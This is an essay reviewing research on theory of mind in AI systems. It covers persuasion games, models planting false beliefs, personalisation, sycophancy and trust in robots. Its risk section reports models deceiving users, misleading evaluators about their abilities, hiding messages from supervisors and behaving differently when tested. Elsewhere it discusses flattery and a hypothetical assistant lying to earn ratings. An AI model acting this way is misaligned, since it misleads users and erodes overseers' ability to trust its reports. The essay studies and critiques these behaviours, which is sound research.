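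The last stage teaches the model kindness. Suppose a user writes that she has lost her job. The model composes a reply, simulates being in her position, and predicts how she would respond and how rewarding she would find the reply. That predicted reward trains the module that decides what to say. If the predictions are accurate, the model should learn to give replies that are good for her.

Hewson has not tested any of this. He also leaves open how the model would infer other people's rewards, which he acknowledges is crucial. As a starting point, he assumes that their rewards resemble the model's own. Simulation theorists make a similar assumption about people, but people share needs that a language model lacks, such as having to pay rent. If the model learned from ratings that long, cheerful answers bring high rewards, it might wrongly predict that someone who has just lost her job would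 like such an answer.

For the purposes of the paper, Hewson also counts only rewards that arise within the conversation. This makes the calculation manageable but leaves out much of what matters to people. If a user asks whether she should put her savings into a restaurant, praise for the plan is rewarding immediately, and the bankruptcy comes two years after the conversation has ended. A system trained on this simplified objective could become a flatterer without any ill will. (Hewson does intend the full objective to cover all future time.)

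Unless it had another rule to protect the loser, a system that adds up rewards would also choose an action that gives 100 people one unit each and makes someone else lose 50, because the total is plus 50. The total leaves out anyone the system doesn't know about. Hewson offers his objective as an example and wants the public to choose the real one democratically, but any replacement would have to specify how much one person may lose for the benefit of others.

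He concedes that the ability to simulate people's thoughts could be used to manipulate them, and that a model with its own idea of kindness would follow instructions less closely and need new safeguards. He also mentions a proposal by Franzmeyer and colleagues that defines altruism as keeping as many options as possible open to another agent. This avoids working out what that agent wants, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be impossible from behaviour alone. But more options are not always better, since a person trying to give up gambling may want fewer.

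### Caring about what someone wants

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, explains why the motive is hard to supply. He considers theory of mind one of the conditions an AI system must meet to be a person. Like Street, he sees benefits for communication and cooperation, but he calls the ability "dual-use" because manipulation and deception also depend on it. He adds that nobody seriously doubted that advanced systems would understand human values, but that it is an open question whether they would act on them.

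Ward observes that GPT-4 had better theory of mind than earlier models and that people rated its behaviour as better aligned with their wishes. He counts this as some evidence for the hopeful view. This evidence has the same weakness as the correlations in children, since GPT-4 differed from earlier models in many other ways, including how its developers trained it to behave.

Ward's most interesting point is that caring about someone's preference for its own sake means having what he calls a second-order preference, a preference about that person's preference. Suppose an assistant books a user the window seat she likes because it has learned that window seats earn good ratings. This assistant wants good ratings, and it might tell her that no window seats were left if that earned them more easily. An assistant that cared about her preference in itself would want her to get the seat because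 she wants it. This requires theory of mind, because a system can't want her wish to come true unless it can represent the wish.

But an agent that can want someone's wishes to succeed can also want them to fail, so, as Ward points out, it is capable of spite. The aggressive robot in the shell game is a crude example, since its goal is defined by what would be good for the player. A robot that knew nothing about her interests could still harm her by accident or while pursuing something else, but it couldn't set out to make her worse off.

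Even a system with a sincere second-order preference that people's wishes come true could change those wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy. Ward cites work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who argue that existing methods assume people's preferences never change, and may therefore unintentionally reward a system for influencing those preferences. A kind system would also need some idea of which influences are acceptable, since teaching someone to enjoy opera changes her preferences too.

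Rewarding a model for caring doesn't guarantee that it will care. Ward notes that a system may not adopt its training objective as its own goal, and may pursue a different one in situations unlike those in its training. This applies to Hewson's objective as much as to ratings. A model rewarded for making people feel better might end up valuing either kindness or merely sounding kind.

### Good intentions that go wrong

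Defenders of machine theory of mind can accept all this and reply that understanding is still necessary. A well-meaning system that misreads people will harm them by mistake, like the assistant that sends the unwanted resignation letter. Making that assistant more devoted to its user would not help, and might make things worse because the assistant would act faster.

An AI system that means well but doesn't understand people is also easy to exploit. Hewson argues that inferring intentions helps people resist manipulation, and that AI systems are vulnerable to it because they lack this ability. For example, an assistant that manages an elderly man's bank account might receive an urgent message from somebody who claims to be his grandson. If the assistant is kind and believes the message, it will send the money. To protect the man, it has to consider what the sender might want and what the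 sender expects it to believe.

Street points out that people's thoughts and feelings are temporary, so a system that adapts to them can soon be out of date. An assistant may correctly infer on Monday afternoon that a user wants to resign, but by Tuesday she may want to keep her job. The assistant needs to track such changes and recognise which of her wishes are likely to last.

This is a good reply, and it shows that keeping machines ignorant of people's minds would have a cost. It doesn't show that improving theory of mind is beneficial overall, because that depends on how people and systems use it. Suppose an improvement produces one unit of benefit each time a system uses it for someone, and k units of harm each time a system uses it against someone. If q is the share of uses that are well-meaning, the improvement does more good than harm when:

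q > k / (1 + k)

If a harmful use does as much damage as a well-meant use does good, more than half of the uses have to be well-meant for the benefits to outweigh the harms. If a harmful use does nine times as much damage, the share has to exceed 90%, and if it does 99 times as much, 99%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they surely differ between a program that teaches fractions and one that negotiates on behalf of strangers.

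Developers can influence both numbers by choosing which abilities to work on. Ward recommends favouring skills that reliably make people better off over those that are just as useful for harm. His examples, taken from research on cooperation between AI systems, include trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what a machine has observed. Being able to prove what it saw helps a machine that is telling the truth but not one that is lying.

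## Persuasion, deception and flattery

A machine predicts what someone will do from what she believes and wants. To influence her, it has to start with the action it wants her to take and work out which belief would lead her to take it. A salesman who wants a customer to buy the more expensive of two phones, for example, needs to know what she already believes and which belief would make her choose that phone. Then he has to decide what to tell her and what to leave out. The three-year-olds who learned to point at the wrong cup were using a simple form of this reasoning.

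*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability planning theory of mind. The Sally-Anne test doesn't measure it, because the child being tested only watches.

### A game of leaving things out

Moore and colleagues test the ability with a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which affects three things. In a scenario about AI policy, these are the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader wins if the target chooses the persuader's favourite proposal. The persuader may withhold facts but can't state false ones.

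The target is a simple program that accepts everything it is told as true and always picks the proposal that ranks highest by its own values. It reveals its information and preferences only if the persuader asks.

Suppose the target likes public trust, dislikes fast development and is indifferent to safety. It gives a proposal a point for each effect it likes and takes one away for each effect it dislikes. Proposal A slows development and leaves trust unchanged. B slows development and raises trust. C speeds up development and raises trust. At the start, the target doesn't know how any of them affects speed, or how B affects trust. The persuader wants A. (The example is invented but follows the game's rules.)

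| What the target knows | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because it keeps its first choice in a tie |
| Also that C speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

To get the target to choose A, the persuader has to reveal two facts and say nothing about B. Praising A is not enough, and if the persuader reveals everything, the target will choose B, which is the best proposal for it. A target that liked fast development would need to hear different facts, so the persuader should ask questions before revealing anything.

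Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two help the persuader, two spoil its plan and five make no difference. If it reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is:

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of revealing both helpful ones if the harmful ones are avoided. Revealing more facts lowers the first chance and raises the second. Revealing six facts is the best compromise and wins 7.5% of the time.

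In half of the games, the screen showed the persuader what the target knew and valued. In the other half, the persuader had to find out. When persuaders had to find out, people won 29% of games and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 18%, a rate not reliably better than chance. When the screen showed the information, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%.

The model could therefore calculate which facts to reveal but didn't gather the information it needed to do so. It revealed 2.3 facts in its first message on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and asked fewer questions. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't help. In small trials of 20 games, it won 60% after reading a transcript of a successful game, and 80% when each turn offered only a choice between asking and revealing. Models in SimpleToM also had an ability that they didn't use until prompted.

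The human scores are probably a poor guide to what people can do. Some participants won every game and others won none, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble understanding the instructions.

### People are easier to persuade than a program

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program that played the target with people. In one experiment, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choices that fit those values. In another, they chose according to their own opinions, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

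| Target | Target's mind | Games won by people | Games won by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Shown | 22% | 65% |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People playing a role | Shown | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own opinions | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own opinions | Shown | 54% | 94% |

When the target was a person whose mental states were hidden, o3 and human persuaders did not differ significantly. When the screen showed the target's mental states, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders with all three kinds of target. But the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. The researchers discarded about two thirds of all games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the values in the survey.

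o3 won half of its games against role-players whose mental states were hidden from it, even though it asked them an average of 0.4 questions a game. The researchers found that the same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games.

Human targets helped the persuader in ways that the program didn't. They volunteered information, such as by asking which proposal was best for the environment. They could also give way when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program stuck to its first choice. The role-players almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information, and in 19% of games they made a better one, so they weren't simply gullible. Targets with their own opinions could also change their values. In one game, o3 argued that strict safety controls often hide problems.

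Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning theory of mind. The results support this for o3, a model from April 2025, but don't establish why it failed against the program. The researchers concede that it may have planned or kept track of information badly, or been confused by a partner that never volunteers information. Whatever the reason, a model that is bad at finding out what people think can still persuade them, partly because people volunteer their views.

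### Planting a belief by moving things around

A machine can also change what someone believes without speaking to her, as Anne did to Sally by moving the marble. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026), Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues put language models in Anne's position. A model controls a small simulated world and receives a list of beliefs to produce. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception.

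Some of the 600 tasks required nested beliefs, such as making one character wrong about what another believes, and many combined two or three goals. Forty people did the same tasks by dragging pictures with a mouse, after passing two practice tasks. The models also answered questions about stories in which someone had already produced the beliefs. They passed a story only if they got every question about it right.

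| | Planted true beliefs (%) | Planted false beliefs (%) | Answered questions about false beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

Gemini was the best at answering questions about false beliefs but succeeded in planting them in only a third of its attempts. GPT-5 did about equally well at both tasks, and was better than people at planting false beliefs. However, its success depended more on the setting (a hospital, a hotel or a wedding reception) than people's did.

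Slater and colleagues call it a "positive signal" for alignment that models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. This seems too hopeful, because the difference appears to reflect how hard the tasks are and doesn't show whether a model would be reluctant to deceive. A model can give a character a true belief by letting her watch what happens, but to give her a false one it has to control what she doesn't see. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and old model, planted true beliefs as well as GPT-5 did, which suggests that those tasks needed little theory of mind. People also did better with true beliefs than false ones, and among the recent models the difference was smallest in the most capable one.

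The tasks are also easier than deceiving a real person, because the characters go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they see. The model never has to find out what they think, which makes the tasks closer to the MindGames condition in which the persuader can see the target's mental states.

### Does knowing the user make a machine more persuasive?

Many people assume that the more a machine knows about someone, the better it can persuade her. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) refers to a consensus on the "decisive role of personalization" and cites an experiment in which personal data raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%.

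*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 participants debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers measured whether participants had moved towards their opponent's side, and compared the results with those of debates between two people who knew nothing about each other.

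| Opponent | Had personal data | Change in the odds of greater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | −15.7% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% |

An 81.2% increase means odds of 1.812 to 1. So when GPT-4 with personal data and a human debater differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812).

This figure combines the effect of being GPT-4 with the effect of having the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates their effect, an increase of 48.7% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487), but the uncertainty is very large (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). Salvi and colleagues originally reported that the difference was significant, but they had made a calculation error, which they corrected in September 2026 in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). They now say the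 comparison can't establish whether personalisation helped. *Successive Training Stages*, published a month later, still gives the 81.2% without mentioning that it comes from a comparison with human debaters.

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a small effect. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, and measured how far participants' agreement with a statement moved on a 0–100 scale. The table shows how much different changes added to the average effect.

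| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word text by it | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

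Personal information never added more than one point, whether the researchers gave a model the user's initial opinion and reasons or trained it on these and nine further facts, such as age and party. This was more information than GPT-4 had in the debates, so a lack of data doesn't explain the small effect.

Two other results support this. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. So did deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. But the second model, which picked the replies, had learned from 56,283 conversations how people react to arguments. Knowing how people in general respond seems to help more than knowing about the person in the conversation.

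The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but not more persuasive. A system can therefore give a user false beliefs without planning to deceive her.

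The two studies disagree less than they appear to, partly because Salvi and colleagues' estimate is so uncertain that it is compatible with a small benefit or none. Both studies also compared models given personal data in advance with models that had no such data but still talked to people. Someone who argues about school uniforms soon reveals what she thinks of them, so a model without prior data on her can still adapt to her. The experiments therefore measure how much the personal data adds to a conversation, which may be much less than understanding the user adds.

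The kind of information a persuader has also matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes signalling that a message is meant for the user, telling her something about herself, and matching the content to what determines her behaviour. Knowing her age and political party helps only a little with matching the content. In MindGames, the persuader can match its facts exactly to what the target knows and values. When the target was a program, o3 won far more often if it could see that knowledge and those values.

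Other recent results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written to suit the recipient raised larger donations than generic appeals in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so using a mistaken model of the user can be worse than using none. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but didn't consistently change how much they gave to charity. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation, so confident statements about its effect were premature.

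On this evidence, personal data usually add little to an argument that would persuade most people. They could add much more in situations such as negotiation, where the right thing to say depends on what a particular person knows and wants.

### Thinking one step further than the other side

Negotiators also have to consider what the other side thinks of them. Suppose Bob often plays Paper in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Ann notices and plays Scissors. If Bob realises that Ann has noticed, he plays Rock. If Ann expects that, she plays Paper. Whoever thinks exactly one step further than the other wins. Thinking two steps further loses, because if Ann has noticed nothing and plays Paper, Bob loses by playing Rock.

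In 2013, Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij simulated agents with and without theory of mind in four competitive games. Agents that modelled their opponent clearly beat those that didn't, and agents that also considered how the opponent modelled them did better still. Adding another level of this reasoning helped little.

In 2017, the same researchers had agents play Colored Trails, a game in which they traded for the coloured chips they needed to cross a board. No agent knew where its partner was trying to go. Modelling the partner's aims had limited benefits. Agents gained much more when they also considered what the partner would infer from their offers, because they could then use offers to communicate what they needed.

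Unequal access to such help would matter most where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a seller would accept £200 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to £260. Any price in between benefits both, and the price determines how they split the £60 difference. If the buyer's assistant works out the seller's limit, the buyer might pay £205 and keep £55 of the £60. If the seller has an equally good assistant, the price may return to about £230, which they would have agreed on without assistants, but both have now paid for one. A landlord who lets hundreds of flats can justify paying for a better assistant than a tenant who signs one lease.

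Where both sides would gain from understanding each other, as in Colored Trails, good assistants could help both. But the simulated agents are much simpler than people, and we can't tell from the games how large either effect would be in a real negotiation.

### Flattery

Sycophancy, or flattery, can come from either a good or a poor understanding of the user. Suppose a user who has quarrelled with her sister and stopped answering her sister's calls asks a chatbot whether she was right, and it says she was. The chatbot may have read her feelings correctly, since she plainly hopes to hear this. It may also have misjudged her lasting interests, since in a month she will probably want her sister back. Or it may have recognised both and chosen the answer that earns a good rating.

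Flattering advice can damage the relationships that users ask about. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises several recent experiments on this kind of advice. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that models' advice was more sycophantic than advice from ordinary people. They then showed that flattering advice can make people less willing to act considerately in a conflict. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure to such advice can make people less satisfied with their dealings with others.

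People tend to like flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the flattering model again. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Better theory of mind would not have solved that problem, because rewarding a model for such feedback encourages flattery even if the model can predict that it will harm the user.

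These experiments show how flattery affects people but not what causes models to flatter. If a model flatters because it reads feelings well, it should flatter most the users who seem to want it. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested this by giving models descriptions of users, rating how much each user would want validation, and checking whether this predicted how far the model gave way in a debate. It also compared the descriptions with neutral text of similar length, in case any extra text had the same effect. Knowing about the user made models more emotionally accommodating, but the effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. So a model can adapt its tone to a user's feelings without necessarily adopting the user's opinions.

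Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of a long questionnaire, and some knew nothing about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. In a trial run, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers changed its instructions to prevent this. A chatbot that escalated its conversation with the woman would make her angrier with her sister, even though it had correctly noticed that she was angry.

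Researchers could separate these explanations by also asking the model what the woman is likely to want in a month and comparing its answer with the advice it gave her. If it predicts the reconciliation and still tells her she was right, it can model her lasting interests but doesn't use them in its advice, and developers need to change what they reward. If it predicts that she will be glad to be rid of her sister, they need to improve its theory of mind. For now, the ratings and the GPT-4o episode make the first explanation more likely for at least part of the problem.

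### Which dangers have evidence

The table gives the evidence for each risk that Nguyen lists, and what would still be needed to show that theory of mind causes it.

| Risk | Evidence that Nguyen cites | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy and targeted scams | Models infer an author's age, sex and education from text | Evidence that they infer beliefs equally well, or that this makes scams work better |
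| Deception | Models deceived users under pressure and misled evaluators about their own abilities | A comparison between models with better and worse theory of mind |
| Unwarranted trust and attachment | Mostly arguments, and a test for manipulative design in chatbots | An experiment that varies the model's theory of mind |
| Exploitation of other AI agents | Some models were easy to exploit in a variant of the board game Diplomacy, and models can provoke bad behaviour in other models | Evidence that the exploiter modelled its victim's beliefs |
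| Escalation of conflicts | Models escalated simulated wars, sometimes to nuclear strikes | Evidence that better theory of mind makes this worse and not better |
| Secret collusion | Models hid information in messages to each other while under supervision | Evidence that they did so by modelling what the supervisor would notice |

The evidence is strongest for deception, and Slater and colleagues have since added to it by showing that GPT-5 can plan how to give another agent a false belief. They instructed the models to do this, so their results show an ability rather than an inclination. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so behaving well in tests is weaker evidence that they will behave well in use.

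Better theory of mind could make escalation more or less likely. A model that understands an opponent's fears might avoid a war that a less perceptive one would start by mistake. Nguyen, however, cites work in which models beat human players at Diplomacy despite being poor at deceiving and persuading them, and suggests that better theory of mind could make models more capable in a conflict.

Nguyen proposes keeping the useful parts of theory of mind while reducing the danger, for example by making a model unlearn some abilities or adjusting its internal activity. These methods might prevent a model from working out exactly which facts to withhold from a particular person, but in MindGames, o3 persuaded people while hardly asking what they thought. This suggests that to make such a model less persuasive, developers would also have to restrict its use of general arguments and large numbers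 of claims, which it needs for honest explanations too.

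## Whether people trust a machine that models them, and whether they should

Cuzzolin and colleagues predicted that people will trust machines more once they realise that machines can reason as humans do. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction by showing people a robot that seems to understand beliefs, then measuring whether they follow its advice or rate it highly. People tend to respond well to such a robot, though the effects are less certain than some of the researchers suggest. In two of the experiments, the robot's advice didn't deserve the extra trust.

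### Taking a robot's word on prices

In *When Would You Trust a Robot?*, Mou, Ruocco and colleagues (2021) showed each participant one of two videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, taking a version of the Sally-Anne test. In one, Pepper passed. In the other, it wrongly said that Anne would look for her cube in its new place. Participants then played a game with Pepper. It offered two prices for an everyday object, the participant chose one, and Pepper agreed or disagreed. If it disagreed, the participant could switch.

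Pepper disagreed eight times in each game. People who had seen it pass the test switched 45% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had seen it fail, a difference of about one switch per person. This is weak evidence, because the analysis included only 29 people. Mou and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. They had planned their sample for a two-tailed test, which gives about 0.09.

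In the questionnaires, both groups gave almost identical answers to the questions about trust. Mou and colleagues also report that people found the robot more credible, human-like and safe if they had seen it pass, but their statistics are inconsistent. They count a t-value of 1.9 as significant and one of −3.9 as not significant, although a t-value further from zero is stronger evidence of a difference.

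Even if the effect is real, theory of mind may not be the cause. A robot that answers an easy question wrongly may seem generally incompetent, so a video of Pepper getting its sums wrong might have put people off just as much.

More importantly, Pepper's disagreement contained no information about the price. The researchers had programmed it to disagree about the same eight objects whichever price the participant chose. Suppose someone picks the right price 60% of the time. Each switch then has a 60% chance of replacing a right answer and a 40% chance of correcting a wrong one, so it lowers her score by 0.2 right answers on average. With these invented numbers, the people who trusted Pepper more would have done slightly worse.

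Mou and colleagues suggest that elderly people might comply more readily with a robot that can adopt their point of view. Whether that would be good for them depends on what the robot asks them to do.

### Trusting a robot that makes mistakes

Rossi, Andriella and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People’s Trust*, varied a robot's competence separately from its apparent theory of mind. At a festival in Barcelona, 123 visitors met a robot that had to guess when a book was published. Each visitor played alongside an actor who posed as another visitor. Both knew the date, and the actor always gave the robot a false hint. With some visitors, the robot announced that it had noticed the lie. With others, it didn't. It then guessed the date correctly for some visitors in each group and wrongly for the rest. (A hidden operator decided when the robot spoke, so it had no theory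 of mind of its own.)

Afterwards the visitors rated how reliable the robot was and how much faith they had in its ability to cope with new situations. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the robot did | Reliability | Faith |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the lie and guessed right | 4.88 | 4.89 |
| Noticed the lie and guessed wrong | 3.75 | 3.89 |
| Missed the lie and guessed right | 4.50 | 3.88 |
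| Missed the lie and guessed wrong | 2.59 | 3.07 |

The robot's reliability rating rose by 1.52 points on average when it guessed right, about twice as much as when it noticed the lie (0.77). A flawless robot without theory of mind averaged 4.50 for reliability, against 3.75 for a robot that had theory of mind but made errors. This contradicts Rossi and colleagues' conclusion that people considered the one with theory of mind more reliable. The two robots were rated equally on faith.

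However, people rated a robot that got a book's date wrong as more reliable if it had caught someone giving a false hint. This is partly reasonable, since noticing the deception is an achievement, but it doesn't make a robot better at dating books.

In the final round, the visitors had to choose between two dates for another book. Whichever they chose, the robot said it believed they were wrong and told them they could change their answer. About three quarters did, with no significant differences between the four versions of the robot. Apparent theory of mind improved people's opinion of the robot without detectably changing how often they deferred to it. According to Rossi and colleagues, 30% of the participants changed a correct answer. In informal interviews, people who had first answered correctly said they felt deceived.

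### A robot that knows where the bowl is

The robots in these two experiments displayed theory of mind but didn't use it to help anyone. In *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022) designed a system that uses it to help people. In their example, Alice puts a bowl in a kitchen cabinet and leaves. The robot Pepper sees Bob move the bowl to a second cabinet. When Alice comes back and takes out a can of soup, Pepper infers that she is making soup and will look for the bowl in the wrong place, so it tells her where the bowl is or moves it back.

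The design also shows that correcting a false belief isn't always helpful. The basic method looks for actions after which Pepper and Alice agree about which plans will work. Pepper could achieve this by moving the bowl and telling Alice only that it is not in the first cabinet. They would then agree that her plan had failed, but she would still have to search for the bowl. Shvo and colleagues therefore also required Pepper to leave Alice with at least one plan that works and that she believes will work.

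Bauer and colleagues summarise that people react favourably to such robots and consider them more helpful and socially competent. But the participants judged videos, which Shvo and colleagues had partly staged. They paused the recording of one scene to put a phone charger in Pepper's hand. They also replaced the robot's voice with their own distorted voices because the room had poor acoustics. The program did work out what Pepper should do, but the robot appeared more capable in the videos than it was.

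Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, studied a robot that fetches several items for a user. It tracks where she thinks the items are and the order in which she wants them. In an experiment with 110 people, taking these beliefs and wishes into account reduced misunderstandings and made the robot's behaviour more transparent, meaning that users understood its intentions, abilities and actions more clearly. Bauer and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people find such robots more trustworthy. The reduction in misunderstandings may be more valuable than the gain in trust, because a user who understands what a robot can do can better tell when not to rely on it.

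*Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* tested whether people's trust in a robot was appropriate. Participants worked through an online maze with one of three robots: a neutral one, one that explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one that mimicked theory of mind. The robot that mimicked theory of mind influenced people's decisions and made their trust more appropriate. Measuring whether trust is appropriate comes closer to measuring justified trust than an average trust rating does. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a person behind the scenes simulated the theory of mind, so the result suggests what a perceptive robot could achieve, not what current programs achieve.

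Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people could invest coins in a robot after watching it take the Sally-Anne test. On average, participants invested more in a robot with better theory of mind, but trust did not differ significantly over the rounds of the game.

### What would make the trust deserved

Philosophers have mostly explained trustworthiness with human beings in mind. According to Annette Baier, trustworthy people act out of goodwill when they do what others rely on them to do. This account doesn't fit a self-driving car, which has no goodwill but can be more or less trustworthy. Katherine Hawley's account requires no particular motive, only that one avoid taking on commitments one fails to fulfil. But a car that made no commitments would then count as trustworthy.

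A more recent account, intended for AI, replaces goodwill and commitments with functions. A system is trustworthy at a task to the extent that it is strongly disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. Some functions come from the designers' intentions, and others come from a history of success. Knives, for instance, still exist partly because they have been good at cutting. If the two conflict, the function from history takes priority. A cancer detector designed to ignore common tumours would follow its design perfectly and still be untrustworthy, because people keep such programs to find tumours.

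On this account, whether modelling the user makes a system more trustworthy depends on what the system is for. A kitchen robot can't reliably help Alice cook without representing her false belief about the bowl. Pepper's role was to advise on prices, and its answer about the cube had no bearing on whether it knew them, so the answer could only make the robot *seem* more trustworthy. The robot at the festival is an intermediate case. Detecting lies is useful when a robot depends on other people's hints, but not when it already knows the date and a visitor is guessing.

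The account has more trouble with companion chatbots, which continue to exist partly because people enjoy them and keep coming back. If that gives them their function, a chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking until three in the morning is working properly. A defender can reply that only a history of *benefiting* users counts, as a heart benefits the animal it belongs to. But then somebody has to decide what benefits a lonely user, which the theory of functions doesn't specify. A good model of the user would help a chatbot with either function, keeping users talking or benefiting them. Companion chatbots are also so new that they have little history, so their function would have to come from the intentions of the companies that build them.

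### How much theory of mind a job requires

Even a system that has to deal with people may need less theory of mind than its designers expect. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) attribute four misconceptions to AI researchers, including themselves. One is that every social interaction requires theory of mind. In their example, you are working in a hot office and a colleague asks you to open the window. You get up without thinking about her mind, and you wonder why she asked only when you notice that she is sitting closer to the window than you are. People rely on habits most of the time and start to reason about each other when something doesn't fit.

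Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend the same approach for machines. Their examples include Maia, a chess program trained on human games. In positions with several sensible moves, it predicts a human player's choice about half the time without representing what the player is thinking. If a system can meet its obligations this way, guessing what the user is thinking takes more computation and creates more chances to misread her.

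Theory of mind involves several skills and is not, as some people assume, a single module that engineers can add to a robot. A hospital robot might have to ask a patient what she wants, infer from her movements what she is reaching for, and work with her so that she takes the right medicine. Brain studies suggest that people use many brain areas for these skills. The differences between them are a further reason not to read much into one success. Someone who has watched Pepper pass a test about a cube may assume that it would understand a patient too.

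Theory of mind varies between people, and assuming that it doesn't is the third misconception. People are generally better at understanding those who resemble them. For example, autistic and non-autistic people sometimes have trouble predicting each other, but less trouble within their own group. The order in which children learn to recognise others' knowledge and beliefs also varies between cultures. A machine has less in common with any of these people than they have with each other. It has different senses and doesn't get hungry, so its designers can't assume that it and its users will interpret a situation the same way.

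The last misconception is that current systems already have theory of mind. Van der Meulen and colleagues take language models' test scores seriously but note that most tests treat the model as an observer. Performance fell sharply in one set of tests where models had to follow each character's perspective through a dialogue. The models often assumed that characters knew things nobody had told them. People who rely on a chatbot in conversation need it to follow perspectives in this way.

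### Crediting the machine with a mind

If another person knows what we believe, we can safely assume that she has a mind. People may draw the same conclusion about a machine that seems to understand them, even when they know it has no mind. Macrine (2026) proposes that they do so because the brain treats fluent, responsive conversation as a sign that somebody is there. For most of human evolution, only living beings that could be hurt spoke fluently and responded to what others did, but a chatbot can do both without a living body.

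This is a testable hypothesis. It predicts that how human a system seems to users will depend on the signals it gives, not on what they believe about it. If that is right, a notice that reads "I am a computer program" will have little effect. Macrine concludes that designers should change the interface instead of trying to educate users.

Treating a machine as though it had beliefs isn't always a mistake, however. Daniel Dennett defended the practice, which he called the intentional stance. It is much easier to predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move than by studying its circuits or code. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs, because there is nothing more to having them.

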